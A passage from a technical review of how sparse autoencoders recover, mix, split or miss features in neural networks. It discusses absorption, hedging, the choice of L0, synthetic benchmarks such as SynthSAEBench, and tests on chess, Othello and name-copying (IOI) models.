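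The penalty explains this second result less convincingly. If all values equal 1 and pairs make up a quarter of the inputs, the true dictionary has an average penalty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, while the diagonal one still has 1.41. The diagonal dictionary has the lower penalty only if pairs make up more than about 41% of inputs. If values instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, with pairs still a quarter of the inputs, the averages are about 0.63 and 0.77, which favours the true features even more. Training may have stopped short of the best solution, or some autoencoders may have reconstructed the inputs less accurately in exchange for a lower penalty.

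The experimenters also tried penalizing the cosine similarity between latents, but this did not help because the diagonal latents have exactly the same angles between them as the true ones. They expect the problem to shrink with larger sets, where each combination is much rarer than its parts.

### Absorption

A sparse autoencoder can learn combinations of features instead of the individual features even when all feature directions are perpendicular. The errors in the rest of this section can also occur without superposition, so finding any of these errors in a dictionary is not evidence about how the network stores its features.

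Absorption can occur when one feature is active only when another is. For example, the word "snake" always starts with S. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ a perpendicular direction for "snake". Both features equal 1 when active. The layer's activation is then w₁ + w₂ for "snake" and w₁ for other words that start with S.

A correct dictionary has latents along w₁ and w₂. Now add a share s of w₁ to the second latent, so that its direction is w₂ + s w₁. To rebuild "snake", the second latent takes the value 1 and the first only needs to supply the rest, 1 − s:

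(w₂ + s w₁) + (1 − s) w₁ = w₁ + w₂.

The reconstruction is exact for every s between 0 and 1. The encoder can produce these values by subtracting s times the "snake" signal from the first latent. If both features are active with probability p₁₁ and the first alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 penalty is

p₁₁(2 − s) + p₁₀.

The penalty falls steadily as s rises. With p₁₁ = 0.2 and p₁₀ = 0.3, it drops from 0.7 at s = 0 to 0.5 at s = 1. Part of this drop comes from the greater length of the second direction. If that direction must have length 1, its latent value has to be √(1 + s²), and the penalty still falls over the whole range, from 0.7 at s = 0 to about 0.58 at s = 1.

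At s = 1, the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "snake", and the "snake" latent has absorbed its direction. A penalty that counts active latents is also lower for this solution, because "snake" needs one active latent instead of two. If "snake" could occur without the "starts with S" feature, its latent would wrongly add w₁ to those activations, and the error would offset some or all of the reduction in the penalty.

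Someone who inspected the first latent would see it respond to most words that start with S and might label it correctly, but the latent would miss an arbitrary set of exceptions. Chanin and colleagues looked for this pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. Shi and colleagues report later results on the same model for Matryoshka autoencoders, which contain a series of nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so general latents cannot rely on specialized ones to cover the cases they miss. At the same sparsity, this design reduced the first-letter absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The language model was unchanged, so such a large drop from a new training objective suggests that most of the measured absorption came from the autoencoder method.

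### Splitting

In splitting, an autoencoder uses many latents for one feature. Suppose a feature produces the activation vector w + eu, where u is a direction perpendicular to w and e is spread evenly between −r and r, with r much smaller than 1. One latent along w leaves an average squared error of r²/3.

If N latents divide the range equally, each covers a width of 2r/N and the error falls to about r²/(3N²). Ten latents reduce the error to a hundredth of what it is with one, and each input still activates only one latent. A dictionary with separate latents for w and for the variation would reconstruct the activation exactly, but it would usually need two active latents. When the penalty on active latents is large enough, the autoencoder gets a lower loss by splitting the feature, and a larger dictionary lets it split the feature further.

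Some split latents may be useful, as when a general latent for dogs divides into latents for different breeds. But the number of latents reflects how much the activations vary, even when that variation matters little to the network. Shi and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction with high variance. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. A second autoencoder, trained to preserve the output and the activations of later layers, used two latents for the same cluster.

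### Hedging

An autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features has to leave some out, and it can lower its error by adding parts of them to the latents it has. Chanin and colleagues named this hedging. Take two perpendicular features that equal 1 when active, and suppose that only the first has a latent. The decoder can add some amount ε of the second direction to that latent and can also adjust its bias. The amount that minimizes the reconstruction error is

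ε = P(feature 2 active | feature 1 active) − P(feature 2 active | feature 1 inactive).

If the second feature is active on 40% of the inputs where the first is active and on 10% of the others, the best direction for the latent is w₁ + 0.3w₂. The coefficient on w₂ is zero when the features are independent and negative when they occur together less often than chance. In text, where most pairs of topics rarely appear together, a latent could therefore contain small negative amounts of many unrelated features.

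In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on an artificial dataset of 50 correlated features. Even at the best sparsity setting, the latents for the more frequent features also contained parts of the rarer features that had no latent.

### The wrong number of active latents

A sparse autoencoder can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and one was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 learned all five directions. They started another at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four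 features each gained a positive component of the correlated feature. Negative correlations led to negative components instead.

The limit on active latents can lead an autoencoder to mix features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂. The first is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and the autoencoder may use only one latent at a time. With latents along w₁ and w₂, it misses one feature whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. With latents along w₁ and w₁ + w₂, it makes no error. This is the same dictionary as in complete absorption, but here it results from a limit on active latents instead of an L1 penalty.

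Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, in a two-feature model that allows one active latent, the true directions do not minimize the error if the features ever occur together, even if they are independent and do so only by chance. But in their five-feature experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix. The difference may be because the autoencoder in the proof has no biases.

The effect is larger with more features. In a dataset of 50 perpendicular features with an average of 11 active, an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 reached a mean squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder that had the true directions but was limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, and on that basis they would have rejected the correct dictionary. An L0 of 5 affected every latent. Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, but many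 others remained correct.

Correcting L0 later in training helped only when it had started too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the autoencoder learned the true features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating a suitable L0 from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Latents that contain parts of the same features overlap more, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0. This worked on the artificial data, and worked approximately when they compressed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also performed best around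 that value, averaged over more than 100 labelled tasks.

Many published autoencoders for language models have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of those in use are too sparse. The agreement between the two measures makes this plausible for the few layers they tested. But in one Gemma layer, overlap was lowest across a wide range of L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

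The overlap measure also assumes that the true directions are close to perpendicular. In the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions, so a correct dictionary would not have the lowest possible overlap. The measure cannot detect every wrong dictionary either, because the diagonal latents for colour-and-shape combinations overlap exactly as much as the true ones.

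## Recovery tests on artificial activations

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions, so researchers also test it on artificial activations whose features they know. They choose feature directions w₁ to wₙ, draw values f₁ to fₙ from a chosen distribution for each sample, and compute the activation h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ. They then train an autoencoder on the samples alone and compare its latents with the true features.

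### An early test in 2022

One of the first tests of this kind, in 2022, used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. About five features were active on each sample, with values between 0 and 1. The researchers trained an autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, matched each true direction to its closest latent, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The autoencoder recovered nearly all the directions over a roughly tenfold range of penalty strengths, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data with the wrong directions.

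The researchers could not calculate this average for a real network, so they looked for signs of success that did not require knowing the true features. On the artificial data, latents began to die when the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed best when the smaller one had the right size. The researchers then trained autoencoders on a language model with 31 million parameters and found neither sign clearly. No latents died, even in a dictionary with more than 100,000 of them, and the average best cosine similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. The model may have had more features than the largest dictionary could hold, but noise or too little training data might have had the same effect.

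Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, object that earlier artificial tests typically had only about two features per dimension. Dictionaries for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so success on the artificial data may be weak evidence about them.

The distribution of feature values can also make a test unrepresentative. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a generator in which every sample has exactly K active features, with values drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about half of them are negative. Because latents in a standard sparse autoencoder are never negative, the autoencoder would need two latents for each feature, one for each sign.

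### Matching latents to features

An autoencoder can learn the right directions in any order, so researchers need a rule for deciding which latent corresponds to which feature. Under a best-match rule, they take each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, then average these values or count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.8. Under a one-to-one rule, they pair latents with features, using each at most once, to maximize total similarity, then average the similarity over the pairs.

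The rules give different results when a dictionary contains duplicates. Suppose w₁ and w₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.9, w₃ is perpendicular to both, and a dictionary has one latent along w₁ and two along w₃. Every feature then has a latent with a similarity of at least 0.9, so the best-match average is 0.97 and all three features count as recovered. One-to-one matching pairs w₂ with the second latent along w₃, which has a similarity of 0 to w₂, so the average falls to 0.67.

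Even random directions match to some degree by chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions in m dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The highest of 3,200 such values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so an untrained dictionary of that size would have an average best match of about 0.35. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the figure is only about 0.15. The same score can therefore be further above chance in one test than in another.

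A similarity above 0.8 is practically impossible by chance in 100 dimensions, but a latent that mixes two features can reach it. If 3,200 features have random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. A latent halfway between a feature and its nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.82 with both, so the best-match rule would count both as recovered.

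Even a well-matched latent can be inactive when its feature is active, so researchers separately score the latent as a classifier for the feature's activity. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that occur when the latent is active. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

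### Good reconstruction with almost no correct directions

For a harder test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features. Each feature was active on 0.625% of samples, so an average of 20 were active at once, with values close to 1. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set its L0 to 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. They counted a feature as recovered if its best match exceeded 0.8.

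| Architecture | Features recovered when all are equally frequent | Features recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful architectures still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues were testing the common assumption that wrong directions reconstruct badly when only a few latents may be active. A rough calculation shows why it fails here. An activation vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the closest of 3,200 random directions, so a single latent can explain 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. If each further latent explained the same share of the remainder, 20 latents would leave only about 8% unexplained. Later latents would explain somewhat less, and an ordinary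 encoder doesn't choose them one after another, but a dictionary could still explain 67% of the variance without containing a single true direction.

The features in this test are also hard to read even with the correct directions. When 20 features are active in 100 dimensions, the interference in each dot product has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, compared with a typical feature value of 1. With more than 3,000 inactive features, many will have larger dot products than the active ones. By a rough estimate, only about seven of the 20 largest dot products would belong to active features. TopK evidently learned the directions anyway, but its 99.9% does not measure how accurately its latents fired, which Korznikov and colleagues did not score.

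They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the number of active features in their data varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a limit of exactly 20 is wrong for most samples.

In the second version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average number of active features stayed at 20. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent.

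These percentages give every feature equal weight, however rarely it occurs. Under this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half of the features but only a small share of the activations. That might be acceptable for summarizing typical inputs, but not for listing every feature.

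### A larger benchmark with related features

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, unlike the features of real text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that includes several kinds of dependence between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active on each sample.

Each sample starts with correlated random numbers, one for each feature. Features whose numbers exceed their thresholds become active, so the thresholds set how often each feature is active. The i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/√i, a version of Zipf's law. The frequencies range from 40% to 0.05% before adjustments for the hierarchy.

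About two thirds of the features belong to trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "poodle" requires "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. A child's value grows with its parent's value. The generator multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results to a constant vector. The directions start out random, and a short optimization reduces their overlaps. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the direction it overlaps most.

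Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. Their one-to-one measure averages over the latents, so a dictionary containing exactly the 4,096 most frequent features could still score perfectly. But a dictionary this narrow encourages hedging, so this width builds one known cause of failure into the benchmark.

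They trained five architectures with L0 values from 15 to 45, and none recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best-matched directions and the highest F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. Shi and colleagues report that a later audit by Chanin, using the same generator, found average matched similarities between 0.56 and 0.79. The audit also found that directions and firing patterns were most accurate at different L0 values.

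Linear probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, which shows that the layer still contained most of the information the latents missed. However, the comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples, had a separately tuned threshold for each feature, and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features.

Stronger correlations between features had a smaller effect than greater overlap between directions. They slightly lowered F1, and they raised explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. An autoencoder that mixes correlated features would show this pattern.

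### Conflicting results on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. Their similarity score uses best matches rather than one-to-one pairs.

| Architecture | Average best cosine similarity, L0 of 20 | Average best cosine similarity, L0 of 100 | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
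| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka comes last in this comparison, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it recovered directions best. The two studies use different matching rules, but their training procedures probably explain more of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted the extra loss that revives dead latents to the nested Matryoshka dictionaries, which improved recovery, especially at low L0. They did not test TopK, so they provide no independent check of its lead. A ranking of architectures on this benchmark partly reflects how well researchers tuned each one.

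Every architecture did better with an L0 of 100 than with 20, although 20 is closer to the average number of active features, about 34. This fits the earlier finding, on smaller artificial datasets, that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

### Encoders that exploit overlap

Matching pursuit, one of the five architectures in SynthSAEBench, replaces the usual encoder with a step-by-step search. It picks the latent with the largest dot product with the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. It explained the most variance on the benchmark but scored poorly on direction and F1.

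Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and reduced the width of the space from 1,536 dimensions to 256, which makes the feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other architectures but rose for matching pursuit, even though the directions and firing patterns it learned became less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction.

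The calculation for random dictionaries suggests that a step-by-step search depends less on having the true directions when the space has fewer dimensions. If every step did as well as the first, 25 steps with 4,096 random directions would explain about 20% of a random vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about 70% in 256.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more powerful encoders are generally better at exploiting accidental overlap, which might explain why simple encoders are so hard to outperform. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) reports a result that counts against this as a general claim. Its method, BeFOND, also searches for the active latents separately on each input. Unlike matching pursuit, BeFOND starts with an estimate of how likely each latent is to be active and revises all the estimates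 together over several steps.

Latents with overlapping directions suppress each other during these steps, an effect known as explaining away. For example, rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the lawn looks the same. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder that applies a fixed function to one weighted sum per latent cannot generally reproduce this effect. Such an encoder cannot give the exact probability that a feature is active if the feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it.

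The proof does not cover TopK, because whether one of its latents is active depends on the values of all the others. This dependence may partly explain why TopK did so well in the tests of Korznikov and colleagues, but nobody has tested this.

On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had the best-matched directions at every level of overlap, and its score declined only modestly as overlap increased. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between latents, recovery worsened as overlap grew. Restoring only the suppressive interactions reversed much of this decline. A more powerful search can therefore improve recovery, at least when it compares competing explanations instead of only reducing the remaining error.

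BeFOND also corrects for the slow learning of rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so a feature active on 0.05% of samples is learned 800 times more slowly than one active on 40%. BeFOND divides its updates by an estimate of how often the feature is active. Adam, the optimizer used to train most autoencoders, only partly corrects for the difference in learning speed.

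With 16,384 latents, one for each feature, BeFOND again led on directions and on F1, including F1 for the rarest quarter of features. This experiment removes the standard benchmark's shortage of latents, but the benchmark still suits BeFOND because the method treats each latent as either on or off, and most features in SynthSAEBench have fairly constant values when active. BeFOND's advantage could be smaller for features whose values vary widely.

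### From artificial data to a real network

A recovery score applies to the distribution that produced the data. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the average number of active features the same and changed only how often each one was active, TopK's score fell from 99.9% to 43%. Without knowing the frequencies in a real network, researchers can't tell which score better reflects how well TopK would recover that network's features. They can't reliably estimate those frequencies from the latents in existing dictionaries, because a dictionary that misses rare features also distorts the estimate of how many there are.

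Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures on their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, are still informative. An autoencoder might fail on a language model because some of the model's features aren't single directions. That can't explain a failure on SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a single direction by construction, but an artificial dataset can be harder than a real layer in other ways.

The same number of features per dimension can pose a much easier problem in a wider layer because the features overlap less, provided that the number of active features doesn't grow in proportion. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of real dictionaries, but they used only 100 dimensions. With the same ratio in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction's strongest overlap with another would average about 0.09, instead of 0.35 in 100 dimensions.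 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even 64 features per dimension overlap by less than 0.08 in 4,096 dimensions after optimization.

Real features could also be harder to separate than random ones. In the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, words that occur together had similar directions. Neither artificial dataset reproduces this pattern, because the researchers choose the directions without regard to which features are active together. The datasets also leave out curved features, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character counts.

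One way to judge a generator is to check whether autoencoders behave on its data as they do on language models. SynthSAEBench passes several such checks. In both settings, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on feature quality but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on feature quality, and latents perform worse than probes. This makes the benchmark more credible, but generators with different features might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building generators on other assumptions and comparing how autoencoders train on each.

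The evidence is mixed on whether methods that do better on artificial data also do better on a real model. BeFOND scored highest on Gemma-2-2B in tests of detecting concepts and of changing one attribute of a fact while preserving others. TopK showed no comparable advantage on that model. Dictionaries with partly random components scored nearly as well there as fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success was specific to their artificial data. Both comparisons rely on indirect scores, since nobody knows the model's true features.

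A test could combine the two settings by adding a few artificial features to activations recorded from a real network. Researchers would know the directions and values of the added features, while the rest of the data would keep its natural frequencies, correlations and overlaps. They could then vary how rare the added features are and how closely these align with existing activity, to find out which kinds of features an autoencoder is likely to miss in that layer.

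## Recovery tests on trained networks with known contents

Researchers can also test recovery on a network that has learned a task with known variables. A network that predicts chess moves, for example, has to track the pieces, and researchers can calculate the true board position for every input. Training determines how the network stores this information, so researchers don't have to invent a geometry. They still don't know the true feature directions, so they usually score latents by when they are active rather than by their directions.

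*SAGE* (2024) describes a trade-off in choosing such tasks. Results from simple settings may not carry over to real-world tasks, but testing on realistic tasks requires detailed knowledge of how the model solves them. At the time, this requirement mostly limited tests on language tasks to small models such as GPT-2 small.

### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on two eight-layer transformers with a width of 512. One learned from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Both networks received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board position from its activations.

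The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth layer. Their main list of chess properties has one entry for each of the twelve piece types (six per side) on each of the 64 squares. They scored the autoencoders in two ways.

The first score, coverage, treats each latent as a classifier that is on when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each property, the researchers take the highest F1 that any latent reaches at any of ten thresholds, then average over the properties:

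coverage = average over properties g of max F1(latent i, g), with the maximum over latents and thresholds.

The second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to represent one property. For each property, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the property holds whenever any of these latents is on. They calculate an F1 score for each predicted board and average the scores over boards.

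To see how the scores differ, suppose a knight is on f3 in 30 of 100 positions, and three latents are each active in a different ten of those 30 and no others. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so the best F1 for this property is 0.5. Board reconstruction gives full credit because the three latents together detect the knight every time.

| What the researchers scored | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
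|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix to the paper lists lower scores for chess piece positions, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for board reconstruction, without explaining the difference. On either set of scores, the autoencoders do far better on the trained network than on the random one, so most of the score comes from what the network learned. The autoencoders also miss information that the probes find, although the probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

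Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between coverage and board reconstruction to latents that represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When active, such a latent reliably indicates the knight, but it is inactive in most positions with a white knight on f3. The sparsity penalty may produce these latents, as in the colour-and-shape example, or the network itself may use the combinations.

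The chess network may also be an example of superposition. Pawns cannot stand on the first or last rank, which leaves 736 possible placements, more than the layer's 512 dimensions. If the network gives each placement its own direction, some of these directions must overlap, and the probes show that the placements are still readable. The network could instead store a smaller set of other variables from which a probe can work out the placements.

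The board scores also showed differences that the usual measures did not. Autoencoders with 8,192 latents scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096, even though they looked no better when the researchers compared sparsity and how well the network predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. However, the tests don't distinguish between all designs. Shi and colleagues report that later board-game experiments found no advantage for Matryoshka autoencoders, which had greatly reduced absorption in the first-letter test.

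Results also depend on what counts as finding a property. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a report titled "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT". This count excludes near misses, whereas coverage gives partial credit for a latent that matches a property imperfectly. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies the approach to Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, using 93 labelled chess concepts to check dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

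### Board scores without a model of the board

A network can appear to represent the position when it tracks only how far the game has progressed. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that detects the third move can predict most of the board. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this with an autoencoder trained on the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its board reconstruction score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when they excluded pieces on their starting squares. The same change lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98. The main chess results therefore exclude pieces on their starting squares.

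The researchers ran a second check on broader chess concepts, using a network with the same architecture but random weights. A linear probe on this network still reached an F1 of 0.89 when predicting whether a player had the right to castle, compared with 1.00 on the trained network. Castling rights tend to disappear as the game goes on, and castling has its own notation in the list of moves. A random network can pass on enough of this information for a probe to use.

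Autoencoder latents benefit in the same way. The best latent for whether a player still has a queen had an F1 of 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one, so the high score is little evidence of what the network learned. For whether the player is in check, the scores were 1.00 and 0.13. This large difference doesn't prove that the network computes checks from the position, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and the trained network may simply have learned to carry that sign forward.

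### Names in a sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a language task whose target is a change in the model's behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and others use this information to copy the name that appears only once.

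Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first. They then built a dictionary from labelled prompts. The vector for value v of an attribute is

u(v) = average activation over prompts with value v − average activation over all prompts.

The researchers approximate an activation by adding the vectors for the prompt's three attribute values to the overall average. This works because the attributes are independent in the prompts they used. If Mary always came first, the average for Mary would also include the effect of her position. For tasks with dependent attributes, they recommend linear regression, which estimates all the vectors together.

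To change Mary to Anna in an activation h, they calculate

h − u(Mary) + u(Anna).

They compare this edit with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contains Anna. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does after the replacement. Edits with the supervised dictionary gave the same prediction as the replacement more than 80% of the time in the parts of the model they tested. For edits to the subject, this agreement was often uninformative, because the model usually made the same prediction when the activation was left alone.

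For each prompt, Makelov and colleagues took the latents active in the original activation and those active in the replacement. An algorithm then removed some of the first group and added some of the second, up to a fixed total, to bring the original as close as possible to the replacement. The autoencoder didn't need to have a latent for Mary or Anna. The test is generous because the algorithm is given the replacement and can choose different latents for every prompt.

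Autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts did worse than the supervised dictionary. Changing up to six of their latents could edit the position and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With autoencoders trained on general web text, edits often required changing 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These web-text autoencoders did about as well as autoencoders trained on the task whose directions were random and fixed.

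In a later post about the work, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024), the researchers attributed part of this result to their choice of autoencoders, which they had not optimized much for these tests. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, compared several designs and used a simple rule to select good ones for editing. TopK autoencoders then almost matched the supervised dictionary. The first study therefore does not show that autoencoders are unsuitable for this task. But almost matching the supervised dictionary at editing does not show that the autoencoders recovered its directions, because different directions can produce the same edit.

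### One attribute in ten latents

The original study also shows that a dictionary can split or miss a variable the model uses. In one of the heads that copy names, the autoencoders spread the position attribute over at least ten latents, although it has only two values. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same position. These sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers saw no clear meaning in them.

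Makelov and colleagues found that the position latents of autoencoders trained from different random starts or on different prompts agreed more than expected by chance, so the split did not come only from fitting one dataset. They reproduced the splitting in artificial data with two clusters, where using many latents could give a lower loss than using one per cluster.

The same head also carries both names, and removing either one from its activations changes the model's preference for the correct name by a similar amount. The autoencoders nevertheless found latents for many indirect objects but few subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, so omitting them would increase the reconstruction error more. When the researchers used their supervised dictionary to shrink those vectors, the autoencoders found more subjects. They use the term occlusion for larger features keeping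 an autoencoder from finding smaller ones. The experiment is good evidence that a feature's size affects whether an autoencoder finds it, because the researchers changed that size directly.

### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can avoid guessing a network's variables by putting a known computation into it. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a program written in the RASP language into the weights of a transformer, which then performs the program's steps in known places. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for an autoencoder-based method on four compiled programs. The score measured whether the method identified which parts of the attention heads the program used, not whether it found the directions of the program's features.

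Compiled networks are also unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). A method can therefore work on them without handling interference. *Tracr* also compresses compiled networks by gradient descent to study superposition, but Gupta and colleagues note that some parts of the compressed networks are still completely zero.

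Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 more realistic transformers to carry out known computations, mostly compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or to an MLP, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced an assigned component's activation with its activation on a second input. They made the matching change in the program and trained the network to match the program's output. They also replaced the activations of components with no assigned step, and penalized the network if its output became incorrect. Without this penalty, a network could match the program while unassigned components did part of the computation.

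This training determines which component carries a variable but not the variable's direction within that component. Gupta and colleagues used the networks to compare methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a computation. They suggest that the networks could also be used to test sparse autoencoders, but they didn't do this because each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition.

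*Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes closer to a test of feature recovery. In its design, an MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The paper compares a sparse autoencoder trained on that output with a transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the MLP's input. On average, the transcoder's closest match to each true vector had a cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's. This is a relative improvement, so it doesn't show that the transcoder found the vectors accurately. Unlike the autoencoder, the transcoder also received the input that determined which neurons were active.

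Artificial languages also let researchers control what a network has to learn. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and Krueger (2024) trained autoencoders on transformers that had learned languages such as nested brackets and a simplified English grammar. They often found interpretable latents, but the results depended heavily on the training setup, and some latents that matched a property of the input had no causal effect on the network's computation. In a similar experiment with the English grammar, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that parts of speech formed separate clusters in the activations. In all but one of the autoencoder designs, some latents were active together across different parts of speech. This would be an error if each part of speech were one feature, but words from different parts of speech can also share properties, such as their position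 in a sentence.

### When the list of variables is wrong

In most of these tests, people choose which properties to look for, and the network may use different ones. In the board-game networks, for example, linear probes failed when researchers labelled pieces as black or white, but succeeded when they labelled them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A researcher who tried only the first set of labels could have concluded that the networks did not represent the board.

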